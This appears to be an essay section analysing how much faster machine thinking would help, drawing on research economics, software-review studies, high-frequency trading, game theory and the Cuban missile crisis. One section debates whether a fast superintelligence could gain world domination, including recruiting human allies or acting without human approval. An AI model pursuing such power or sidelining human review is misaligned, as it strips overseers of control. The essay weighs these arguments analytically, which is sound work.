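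In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected both the idea that greater intelligence would transform the world instantly and the view that real-world data and social factors limit progress so strictly that it would add very little. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He thought a project such as curing cancer might have a minimum duration that no intelligence could reduce, because many experiments have to build on earlier ones.

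Even so, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. One of his reasons was that some discoveries are made long after the necessary facts are known. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also expected AI to get around many bottlenecks over time. His forecast amounts to a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, an extremely fast mind would achieve this if waiting took up a tenth of the time the work takes now, but nobody has measured that share.

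In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones expressed the idea of marginal returns as a formula. In his main example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people, and strong work on one task only partly makes up for weak work on another. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5, but the laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 because it can move the money it saves to the tasks that people still do.

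If AI could improve only half of the machine work, because the rest depends on things like microscopes and buildings, the gain would fall to 1.44. Automating human tasks would bring larger gains. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of them would make progress four times as fast, and automating nine-tenths would make it 225 times as fast. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. His figures measure progress per dollar. The gain in calendar time may be smaller, because a lab can spend more to hire technicians but often cannot make cells grow faster.

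The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and institutions. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades. As *Lab vs. Life* summarises their view, researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and experience from real use feeds back into research. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades partly because they had to learn by driving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

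This argument is strongest for benefits that depend on millions of people changing how they work. In a conflict, one government or company could use a fast mind without waiting for everybody else, and a government at war can waive some of its own rules. It would still have to build enough of a new weapon and train soldiers to use it.

### The slow corporation

Arguments for the opposite view often start with AI research, where experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland asked readers to compare three imaginary AI companies. The companies have the same total amount of computation, equal to 10 million years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip, but very different amounts of human thought.

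| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | All equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person, so its 50 years correspond to one calendar year. About a factor of three comes from working around the clock, so the researchers are at most about 17 times as fast as a person per hour worked.

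Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. He argued that if losing so much thinking time slows progress this much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up to a similar degree. He therefore expected AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

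But speeding up a laboratory's thinking may help it less than an equal slowdown would hurt it. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, its work would take 25.5 times as long if its thinking slowed 50-fold, but would go less than twice as fast if its thinking sped up 50-fold. If waiting took only 2% of its time, the same speed-up would make its work about 25 times as fast.

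Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated a general form of this objection. They imagined aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. The aliens might also suspect that faster thinking would gain them little, and they would be wrong. Unless we know that returns start to diminish at our own speed, we should not assume that our suspicion is more reliable than theirs. This is a good reply to somebody with no information about research, but we can measure how much of their time researchers spend waiting. Researchers in the example laboratory wait half the time. Aliens running the same laboratory would wait only 2% of the time, so they would be right to expect a large gain from faster thinking.

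Another objection is that companies have adapted to their present balance of staff and computers, so adding far more thought without more computers might help little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves it. Greenblatt doubted that this mattered much, because AI research had kept advancing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. But that growth shows that research can use far more computing power per researcher, not that it can use far more thought per computer, as AutomatedCorp would need to.

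A commenter on the post thought the main limit was the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to the largest ones. Small experiments may teach researchers nothing about abilities that only large models have. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Greenblatt replied that the company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. By his estimate, this might mean training with a thousandth of the computing power, which would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A company that worked 20 times faster could make up that loss in less than three months.

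The thought experiment therefore depends on how well researchers can substitute thinking and small experiments for large ones. Greenblatt accepted that real experiments could settle this, for example by varying the amount of labour and measuring the results.

### Evidence from software work

Software companies provide some field evidence, because AI has greatly sped up writing code but not every step after it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code autocompletion, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

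| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for reviewing and combining it. In their model, if 1% more code normally lets the next stage produce 0.5% more, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

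The number of new apps increased in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find good ones. The study could not measure software quality directly, and it left out software that companies write for internal use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier work and removes company-wide trends, is 1.46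 times. The gain built up over months of AI use, and in code projects started before 2022 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Human review did not keep up, as the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers did not undo a larger share of changes, but they could not rule out slower harm, such as code that is hard to maintain.

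The pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted.

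These studies show that speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to the next, and that an organisation may respond by checking less. They do not show how much a far faster mind would gain. The AI tools mostly sped up writing code, whereas a mind with the full range of human abilities could also review the code, fix it and decide when to release it. Most of the delays came from people, not from physical limits, so the mind's owners could avoid many of these delays by letting it act without approval. If they kept a five-minute human check, a mind with S = 1,000 would wait about three and a half subjective days for each answer.

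## What speed has earned high-frequency traders

Share trading has few of these waits, because computers send the orders, match them and confirm the trades without waiting for human approval. High-frequency trading firms buy and sell all day, often holding a share for only seconds or minutes. For about 20 years they have competed for money while acting thousands of times faster than people.

### How a faster firm takes a stale quote

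An exchange keeps an order book for each share, listing the standing offers to buy and sell it. Many of these offers, or quotes, come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. If two firms try to take the same quote, the one whose message arrives first gets it.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.01. Share prices then jump in Chicago, and everybody can see that the shares are now worth about £10.03. The market maker sends a cancellation for its stale quote while firms A and B send orders to buy. A's order arrives first, the cancellation 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, and B's order 3 microseconds after that. A gains about £20 at the market maker's expense, and B gets nothing, just as it would have if its order had arrived a full second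 late.

Market makers expect to lose some of these races, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses. Other investors therefore pay for these losses.

Many races start in Chicago, where traders buy and sell futures (contracts for later delivery) on the S&P 500 index of American shares. A fund that holds the same shares trades in New York and New Jersey. In data from 2010 to 2012, *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) found that trading in the fund rose about 30-fold when the futures price moved.

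### Shorter windows and steady profits

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied this pair of investments in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. When the futures price moved first, a trader could buy whichever was cheaper and sell the other. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but their profitability stayed the same. The three economists estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year in total.

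A person takes about 300 milliseconds to react, so people were already too slow to compete by 2005. Firms then became roughly 14 times faster, but they could gain only a larger share of what other machines would have taken.

### Who wins the races

Ordinary market records show only the orders that changed the order book, so they leave out traders who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed orders and cancellations that came too late. The records contained 2.2 billion messages about Britain's 350 largest listed companies from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

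In the study, a race meant that at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and their messages arrived too close together, in most cases within about 200 microseconds, for the second sender to be reacting to the first. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random arrivals would have produced fewer than four near-coincidences a day.

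The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races in a typical large company's shares took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

| Firms, ranked by races won | Share of races won | Share of races lost |
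|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 15% | 19% |
| Fourth to sixth together | 28% | 22% |
| All others | 18% | 15% |

The share lost counts only the first failed message in each race. Even the most successful firm lost nearly as often as it won, because its rivals were almost as fast. Firms outside the top six seldom won, but they supplied 58% of the quotes that winners took. The leading firms therefore had nearly even odds against each other and made much of their money from slower participants. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools, private venues that often copy their prices from public exchanges. When those prices were out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades.

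The average race in London was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about £60 million a year for British shares and $4.8 billion for shares worldwide in 2018. Different definitions of a race gave global totals between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The global figure is a rough extrapolation from one exchange and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. It is also small relative to the value traded, about £4.20 for every £100,000.

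Evidence from other markets is less direct. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds that futures orders in Chicago also arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data do not include the failed orders that would confirm it.

### Rank and revenue

If the first order to arrive takes everything, a firm's income should depend on its speed relative to its rivals, not its absolute speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), using Swedish trading records from 2010 to 2014. They tracked 16 high-frequency firms trading the shares of 25 large companies and measured how quickly each firm could follow one trade with another.

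A firm's speed rank explained differences in revenue, but its absolute speed did not. The five fastest firms earned substantially more than the rest, and the single fastest did especially well. The fastest firms made more trades but earned about the same per krona traded, so speed helped them reach more opportunities but did not make them better at judging what a share was worth.

Fast firms might also be better managed, which could explain their higher revenue. To check this, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections. Firms that then moved up the speed ranking performed better than firms that moved down. This is good evidence that rank itself matters, though firms chose whether to buy the upgrade.

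Over the five years, new firms entered and everyone's reaction times fell, but a few leading firms kept as large a share of the revenue as before. New entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

### What the race costs

In 2010 the company Spread Networks opened a straighter fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey, at a reported cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round-trip time from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Its cost equalled four years of the estimated total profit from trading S&P 500 futures against a fund tracking the same index, although traders also used the cable for other trades.

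The cable was the fastest route for only about two years. Chains of microwave towers then brought the round trip below nine milliseconds, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass. Microwave links sometimes fail in bad weather, but *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) argues that traders would much rather have the fastest link, even if it is occasionally unreliable. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* put the cost of the new cable and microwave links, including five years of operation, at more than $500 million. In 2017 another company agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half the cable's reported cost.

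Firms keep paying for speed because a firm that stopped would lose more than it saved. Suppose two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from stale quotes, and each can rent a faster link for £3 million a year. If neither rents it, each earns £5 million. If only one does, it takes all £10 million and keeps £7 million after rent, while the other gets nothing. If both do, each keeps £2 million. Renting is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both rent, and £6 million goes to the owner of the link. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the real race as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

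In practice, the leading firms have kept some of the gain. Baron and colleagues examined the accounts of five large trading firms and found no sign that higher revenue came with higher costs. A firm that stays ahead can be very profitable, but it has to keep buying improvements.

The profit from speed also depends on the exchange's rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. Being a few microseconds ahead would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating races to trade first would cut the cost of making an immediate trade by 17%.

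### Industry revenue

The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency firms' revenue from American shares fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to under $1 billion in 2017. Calmer markets and competition contributed to the fall. The 2017 figure is hard to reconcile with the London study, whose method implies about $2.7 billion in race profits on the three largest American exchange groups in 2018. Part of the difference may be that firms that win races also lose money when rivals trade against their stale quotes. The estimates are uncertain and give only a rough sense of scale.

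Large trading firms have since earned far more. The New York firm Jane Street reported about $20.5 billion in trading revenue for 2024 and passed that figure in the first nine months of 2025. Very little of this can have come from being microseconds faster than rivals. Jane Street trades bonds, options and funds on a huge scale with its own capital, and holds some positions for days or longer. Its 2024 revenue was about four times the estimated total from races in all the world's share markets in 2018.

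### Many small wins and one large loss

Virtu, another large high-frequency firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days. Yet Aquilina and colleagues note that its chief executive said at about the same time that only 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable.

These two figures are compatible because good and bad luck largely cancel out over many trades. Suppose each trade wins or loses £1, the chance of winning is 51%, and the trades are independent. A firm making 1,000 trades a day would lose money on about a quarter of days. With 10,000 trades a day, it would lose money on about 2% of days, and with 25,000, on about one day in 1,300. Virtu's real trades varied in size and were not independent, but the same principle applies. Speed lets a firm repeat a tiny advantage so often that luck has little effect on whether it makes money. A government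 deciding whether to go to war cannot do this, since it may make only one such decision in a generation.

Repetition also multiplies losses when the program is wrong. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and the new instructions set off an old, unused function on that server. The function did not track which orders had already gone through, so it kept sending more. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, Knight sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and investors had to rescue it within days.

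Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the losses grow faster. They had to work out what was wrong at human speed while Knight's machines kept trading. A mind with S = 1,000 would have had 31 subjective days in those 45 minutes to read the emails and find the fault.

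### Reacting first and thinking longer

High-frequency trading is evidence about reacting first, in races that leave almost no time to think. The quickest reaction to an exchange message in the London data was 29 microseconds, about 10,000 times faster than a person's. At 54 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra takes more than 600 times as long to produce one token. A program that must respond in 29 microseconds can do little more than apply a short rule, such as buying the fund when the futures price rises by a certain amount.

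People and slower programs look for signals and write the rules beforehand. Nobody has measured how much a firm would gain from doing that thinking a thousand times faster. High-frequency firms can also compete on things other than speed. Only about half of those in the Swedish study reacted at close to the fastest speed. Baron and colleagues suggest that the others may use their computers to combine information from news and orders.

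The value of a head start also runs out quickly. In the London races for the largest companies' shares, the winner's average gain grew from £0.40 when measured a millisecond after the race to £1.95 after ten seconds. It then stopped growing because the price had fully adjusted to the news.

For trades held for days or months, a few seconds hardly matter. Suppose an analyst works out that a share is 5% too cheap and expects the gap to close evenly over 100 trading days. Buying a day sooner gains 0.05%. Being right about the share matters far more, and extra thinking could help with that.

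The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, is the best-known evidence that extensive analysis can be profitable at horizons of days, at least for one exceptional firm. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that Medallion earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, usually holding investments for between a day and two weeks. Its staff spent decades collecting old prices and testing patterns in them. Renaissance limited the fund's size because larger trades would have moved prices and used up the profit.

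The same firm has done much less well with its funds for outside investors, which hold shares for months. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% before fees, while the largest of the outside funds lost around a fifth. One bad year proves little, but the outside funds have never come close to Medallion's record, despite using the same firm's researchers and computers. The two kinds of fund also differ in ways other than how long they hold shares.

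One reason may be that slow strategies take much longer to test. Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the yearly return varies. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, found a median ratio of 4.3 among firms trading S&P 500 futures. To tell skill from luck with reasonable confidence, one needs roughly

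years of results = (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)².

At a ratio of 4.3 this takes about 11 weeks. A strategy that holds shares for months might have a ratio of 0.5, which would take 16 years. A fast mind could test the strategy on old prices in an afternoon, but if it tried thousands of strategies on the same prices, some would look good by luck. It would have to wait for new prices to find out which ones.

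## Extra thinking time against an opponent who also thinks

High-frequency traders mostly race against rivals that are almost as fast. A speed superintelligence might face opponents who think a thousand times more slowly, and some people expect such a lead to settle any conflict. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) opened a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the idea in an online reading group, whose members disagreed about how large the lead would have to be.

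### The case for a decisive advantage

In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. They mean machines that are cleverer as well as faster. An argument from speed alone needs four premises.

Machines could think far faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that transistors switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons fire. Even if a transistor had to switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one neural firing, the machine would be 10,000 times faster. This is an estimate of what physics allows, and it leaves out the time that present-day chips spend moving data.

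People who make this argument sometimes show doubters a slow-motion video of passengers on a station platform, who look almost like statues. They say the video is slowed about a hundredfold, then ask the viewer to imagine machines deciding and acting ten million times faster than people. One viewer calculated from the camera's frame rate that the video was slowed only about 26-fold. The video gives a vivid idea of how slow people would look to such machines, but it encourages viewers to assume that actions would speed up as much as thoughts.

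The extra thinking must also lead to better decisions than the opponent makes. This is likely in areas where the returns to further thinking diminish slowly or the machine can check its own answers, but much less certain in strategy.

Better decisions must then turn into power. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a strong lead on one or two dimensions might be enough, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example of winning with fairly small advantages. A member of the reading group pointed out that a few hundred men had twice conquered an empire of millions, under Cortés and under Pizarro. Others replied that the Spanish captured their opponents' leaders, brought diseases they were immune to, and had many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI would have allies too, and might start as the strategic adviser to one side in a human war. A mind with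 S = 1,000 could phone hundreds of possible recruits at once and consider every sentence at length before speaking. Still, we can learn little about speed from the conquests, because nobody thinks the Spanish won by thinking faster.

The last premise is that nobody responds in time. A reading group member suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another member doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If the second member is right, even being the only country with a new superweapon might not have been decisive.

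### The case against

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the scale of the advantage. The group was discussing whether a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He noted that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so the team's share would have been about an eighth. A 1,000-fold gain would have left it smaller than the world's armed forces.

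Another member objected that the team could steal what it did not produce, or sabotage its rivals' ability to cooperate. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world and go unpunished. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive if it took everyone by surprise, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals unlike ours to join society and campaign for legal rights.

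Another objection is that the rate of good decisions matters more than subjective speed. A society whose members think 100 times faster than we do, but who each make a decision only once a century, would probably fight fewer wars than ours. The world's total rate of good decisions has risen greatly with population and wealth, yet wars do not seem to have become much more frequent. On this view, fast machines would continue that trend.

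The usual reply is that growth added people without making any leader think or hold meetings a thousand times faster, which speeding up thought would do. The historical evidence is also weak, since there have been few wars and many other things changed at the same time.

These positions differ less than they seem to. A mind that needs a thousandth of the time for each decision can make a thousand times as many, if information and the means to act arrive fast enough. But a government that receives ten reports a day that call for a new decision can make no more than ten informed decisions a day, however fast it thinks.

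Physical action is slow too, so Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster thinking. A drone that flew 100 times as fast would need 10,000 times the kinetic energy.

### What a slower player can guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value v:

v = max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y).

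Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and E(x, y) is the first player's average gain. The first player can guarantee at least v on average, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. A strategy that gives this guarantee is called a minimax strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose a slow player does this by rolling a die that the fast player cannot see. The table shows the fast player's gain.

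| Fast player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Every choice has an average payoff of zero, so every mixture or sequence of choices does too. The fast player would gain nothing by thinking between rounds, even for a subjective century.

The value of a game can favour one side. Suppose an attacker gains 100 points by crossing a large bridge or 50 by crossing a small one, but nothing if the bridge is guarded. The defender can guard only one. If the defender rolls a die and guards the large bridge two-thirds of the time, the attacker averages about 33 points at either bridge, however long it thinks.

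The guarantee covers only the game that the defender has in mind. If the attacker discovers an unguarded ford, it can cross there and get the full 100 points. A fast mind would therefore often do best by looking for moves its opponent hasn't considered. The guarantee also depends on knowing the minimax strategy, and nobody knows it for chess, let alone for a war.

### Learning an opponent's habits

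Most people do not play minimax strategies, so a fast mind may be able to exploit their mistakes. Suppose the slow player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A player who always plays paper gains 0.1 points a round on average.

The fast mind has to notice the habit before it can use it. Over n rounds, a player with no habit would choose rock about a third of the time, and the standard deviation of that share would be about 0.47 ÷ √n. After about 200 rounds, the difference between 33% and 40% is two standard deviations. Playing 200 rounds takes three hours and 20 minutes at one round a minute. It takes almost four years if each round is a weekly convoy, and the enemy may have changed its habits by then.

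Knowing how people generally behave can shorten the wait. In a 2014 experiment by Wang, Xu and Zhou, 360 students played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors each. Winners tended to repeat their last choice and losers tended to switch. A fast mind could study such records before the contest and then need fewer rounds to check whether its opponent fits the pattern.

Exploiting a habit is also risky, because a player who always chooses paper will lose every round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. An opponent could also deliberately lose a few low-stakes rounds to fake a habit, then break it when the stakes are high.

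### Preparing during the opponent's turn

A player who thinks longer also gives the opponent longer to think. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) models this with a game in which both players prepare during a turn, but only the player whose turn it is uses clock time.

In one version, the player to move can choose a safe option worth nothing or launch an attack. The attack becomes available after d units of preparation, which the attacker does at a rate of r per period. The defence needs c units. The defender prepares at a rate of λ while the attacker thinks and at a rate of q on its own turn, which lasts T periods. If neither side has prepared in advance, an attack launched after t periods succeeds when

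r × t ≥ d and λ × t + q × T < c.

In Seven's example, the attacker has four periods to think. The attack takes four units of thinking, and the attacker does two per period, so it is ready after two periods. The defence also takes four units, but the defender does only one per period and has one period to reply. If the attack comes after three or more periods, the defender will find the defence in time. The attacker should therefore think for exactly two periods and then attack.

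The rest of this table changes the numbers in that example.

| Case | Attack ready after | Defence works from | Successful times to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven's example | 2 periods | 3 periods | 2 |
| Attacker half as fast | 4 | 3 | none |
| Attacker 1,000 times as fast | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 1 | 1 | none |
| Defender has four periods to reply | 2 | 0 | none |

A huge speed-up helps the attacker strike earlier but does not delay the defence. Doubling both sides' speed removes the attacker's opportunity to strike, because the defender can do more in the one period it has to reply. A slow defender is also safe if it has enough time to reply.

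Seven shows that if every move were available from the start, the players in this zero-sum model could do no better than make the best move at once. Extra thought has value in the model only because it makes new moves available. Real players also think because they don't know which move is best, and Seven treats this as a separate problem.

An attacker who wants to be certain before moving must check every reply the opponent could find. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies. The opponent examines one an hour during the attacker's turn and has ten more hours on its own turn. An attacker working at the same pace stays ten replies behind and can be certain only after checking all 1,000, which takes six weeks. An attacker twice as fast catches up after ten hours, and one a thousand times faster catches up within the first hour.

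This is theory, without data from real contests. It assumes that both sides examine the replies in the same order and can see how much the other has prepared. A real attacker would rarely know its opponent's order or level of preparation, and might miss the one reply its opponent finds.

### One fast mind and a staff of 4,200

A week has 168 hours, so a mind that works round the clock at S = 1,000 does 168,000 hours of thinking a week, as many as 4,200 people working 40 hours each. A single mind would need a speed-up of about 6,000 to match the hours of the roughly 25,000 people who work in the Pentagon.

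The fast mind's advantage over a large government is therefore in serial thinking. Suppose a problem has 100 steps, each of which takes a person eight hours and depends on the one before. A staff working in three shifts would need about 33 days, plus time to hand over the work. The fast mind would finish in 48 minutes. It would also avoid meetings, whereas the staff would need 8.8 million conversations for each member to speak to every other once.

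The staff can do things that one mind cannot. Its members have had different careers and make different mistakes, so one may notice what others missed. They can question witnesses in a hundred towns on the same morning, or visit an ally in person. If one of them is corrupt, thousands of others can object.

Copies of the fast mind would have some of the staff's advantages. Six copies would match the Pentagon's hours, and 1,000 would match those of 4.2 million people. They could work on separate questions and confer at machine speed. But they would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies would be much less reassuring than agreement among a thousand people with different backgrounds.

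An opponent might also buy more thinking at a lower speed. At OpenAI's prices from March 2027, the standard service would provide six times as much thinking as Ultrafast for the same money, which helps if the work can be split up.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove them. A mind with S = 1,000 would have had almost 36 subjective years in those 13 days. Both sides would have lost a nuclear war, so the crisis was not a zero-sum game, and better thinking by either side could have helped both.

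Several days of discussion changed Kennedy's choice. White House recordings show that on the first day he expected to destroy the missiles with an air strike. By 20 October he had decided on a naval blockade, which he announced two days later. His advisers had warned that an air strike would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and kill Soviet soldiers, and that Khrushchev might respond by seizing West Berlin. A blockade would put pressure on Khrushchev and still allow an air strike later. That December Kennedy told television interviewers that his government would probably have chosen less prudently if it had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

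A fast mind could have reached many of these arguments almost at once. Defence secretary Robert McNamara suggested a blockade on the first evening, and four days of discussion would take less than six minutes at S = 1,000. But some relevant facts arrived only during the week, as reconnaissance aircraft photographed more missile sites. On 21 October the general responsible for planning the strike told Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the missiles.

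Kennedy could take this time because the Soviet government did not know that he had found the missiles. In terms of Seven's model, λ was close to zero, so Khrushchev was not preparing a reply while Kennedy deliberated. The delay still had a downside, because Soviet crews kept working on the launch sites.

After Kennedy's announcement, time helped both sides. By 25 October Khrushchev had told his colleagues that he was prepared to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over the island, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured attacking the responsible site if this happened, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next morning. Faster American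 retaliation might have ended the negotiations before the two sides could agree.

The leaders also had to wait for each other's messages. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. At S = 1,000, that is 500 subjective days, but a leader could not have worked out exactly what the letter would offer just by thinking for longer.

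American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had roughly 100 tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. They also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000. Photographs taken during the crisis showed a launcher for short-range rockets that could carry either ordinary or nuclear warheads. Analysts could suspect from the photographs that tactical warheads were present, but could not confirm it. McNamara learned that the warheads had been there at a conference in Havana in 1992.

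A fast mind could still have worked out how much the uncertainty mattered. Suppose an invasion would be 50 points better than a blockade if there were no tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 points worse if there were. The blockade is then better if the chance of such weapons is above about 5%, so a planner who knows the chance is higher than that can choose without finding out whether the weapons are there.

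The Americans also did not know that each of four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Washington had explained these signals to Moscow, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. One officer on board later recalled that the captain ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, and that others, including the senior officer Vasily Arkhipov, then calmed him down. Historians dispute how close he came to firing it, but neither government could have reached him in time to advise him.
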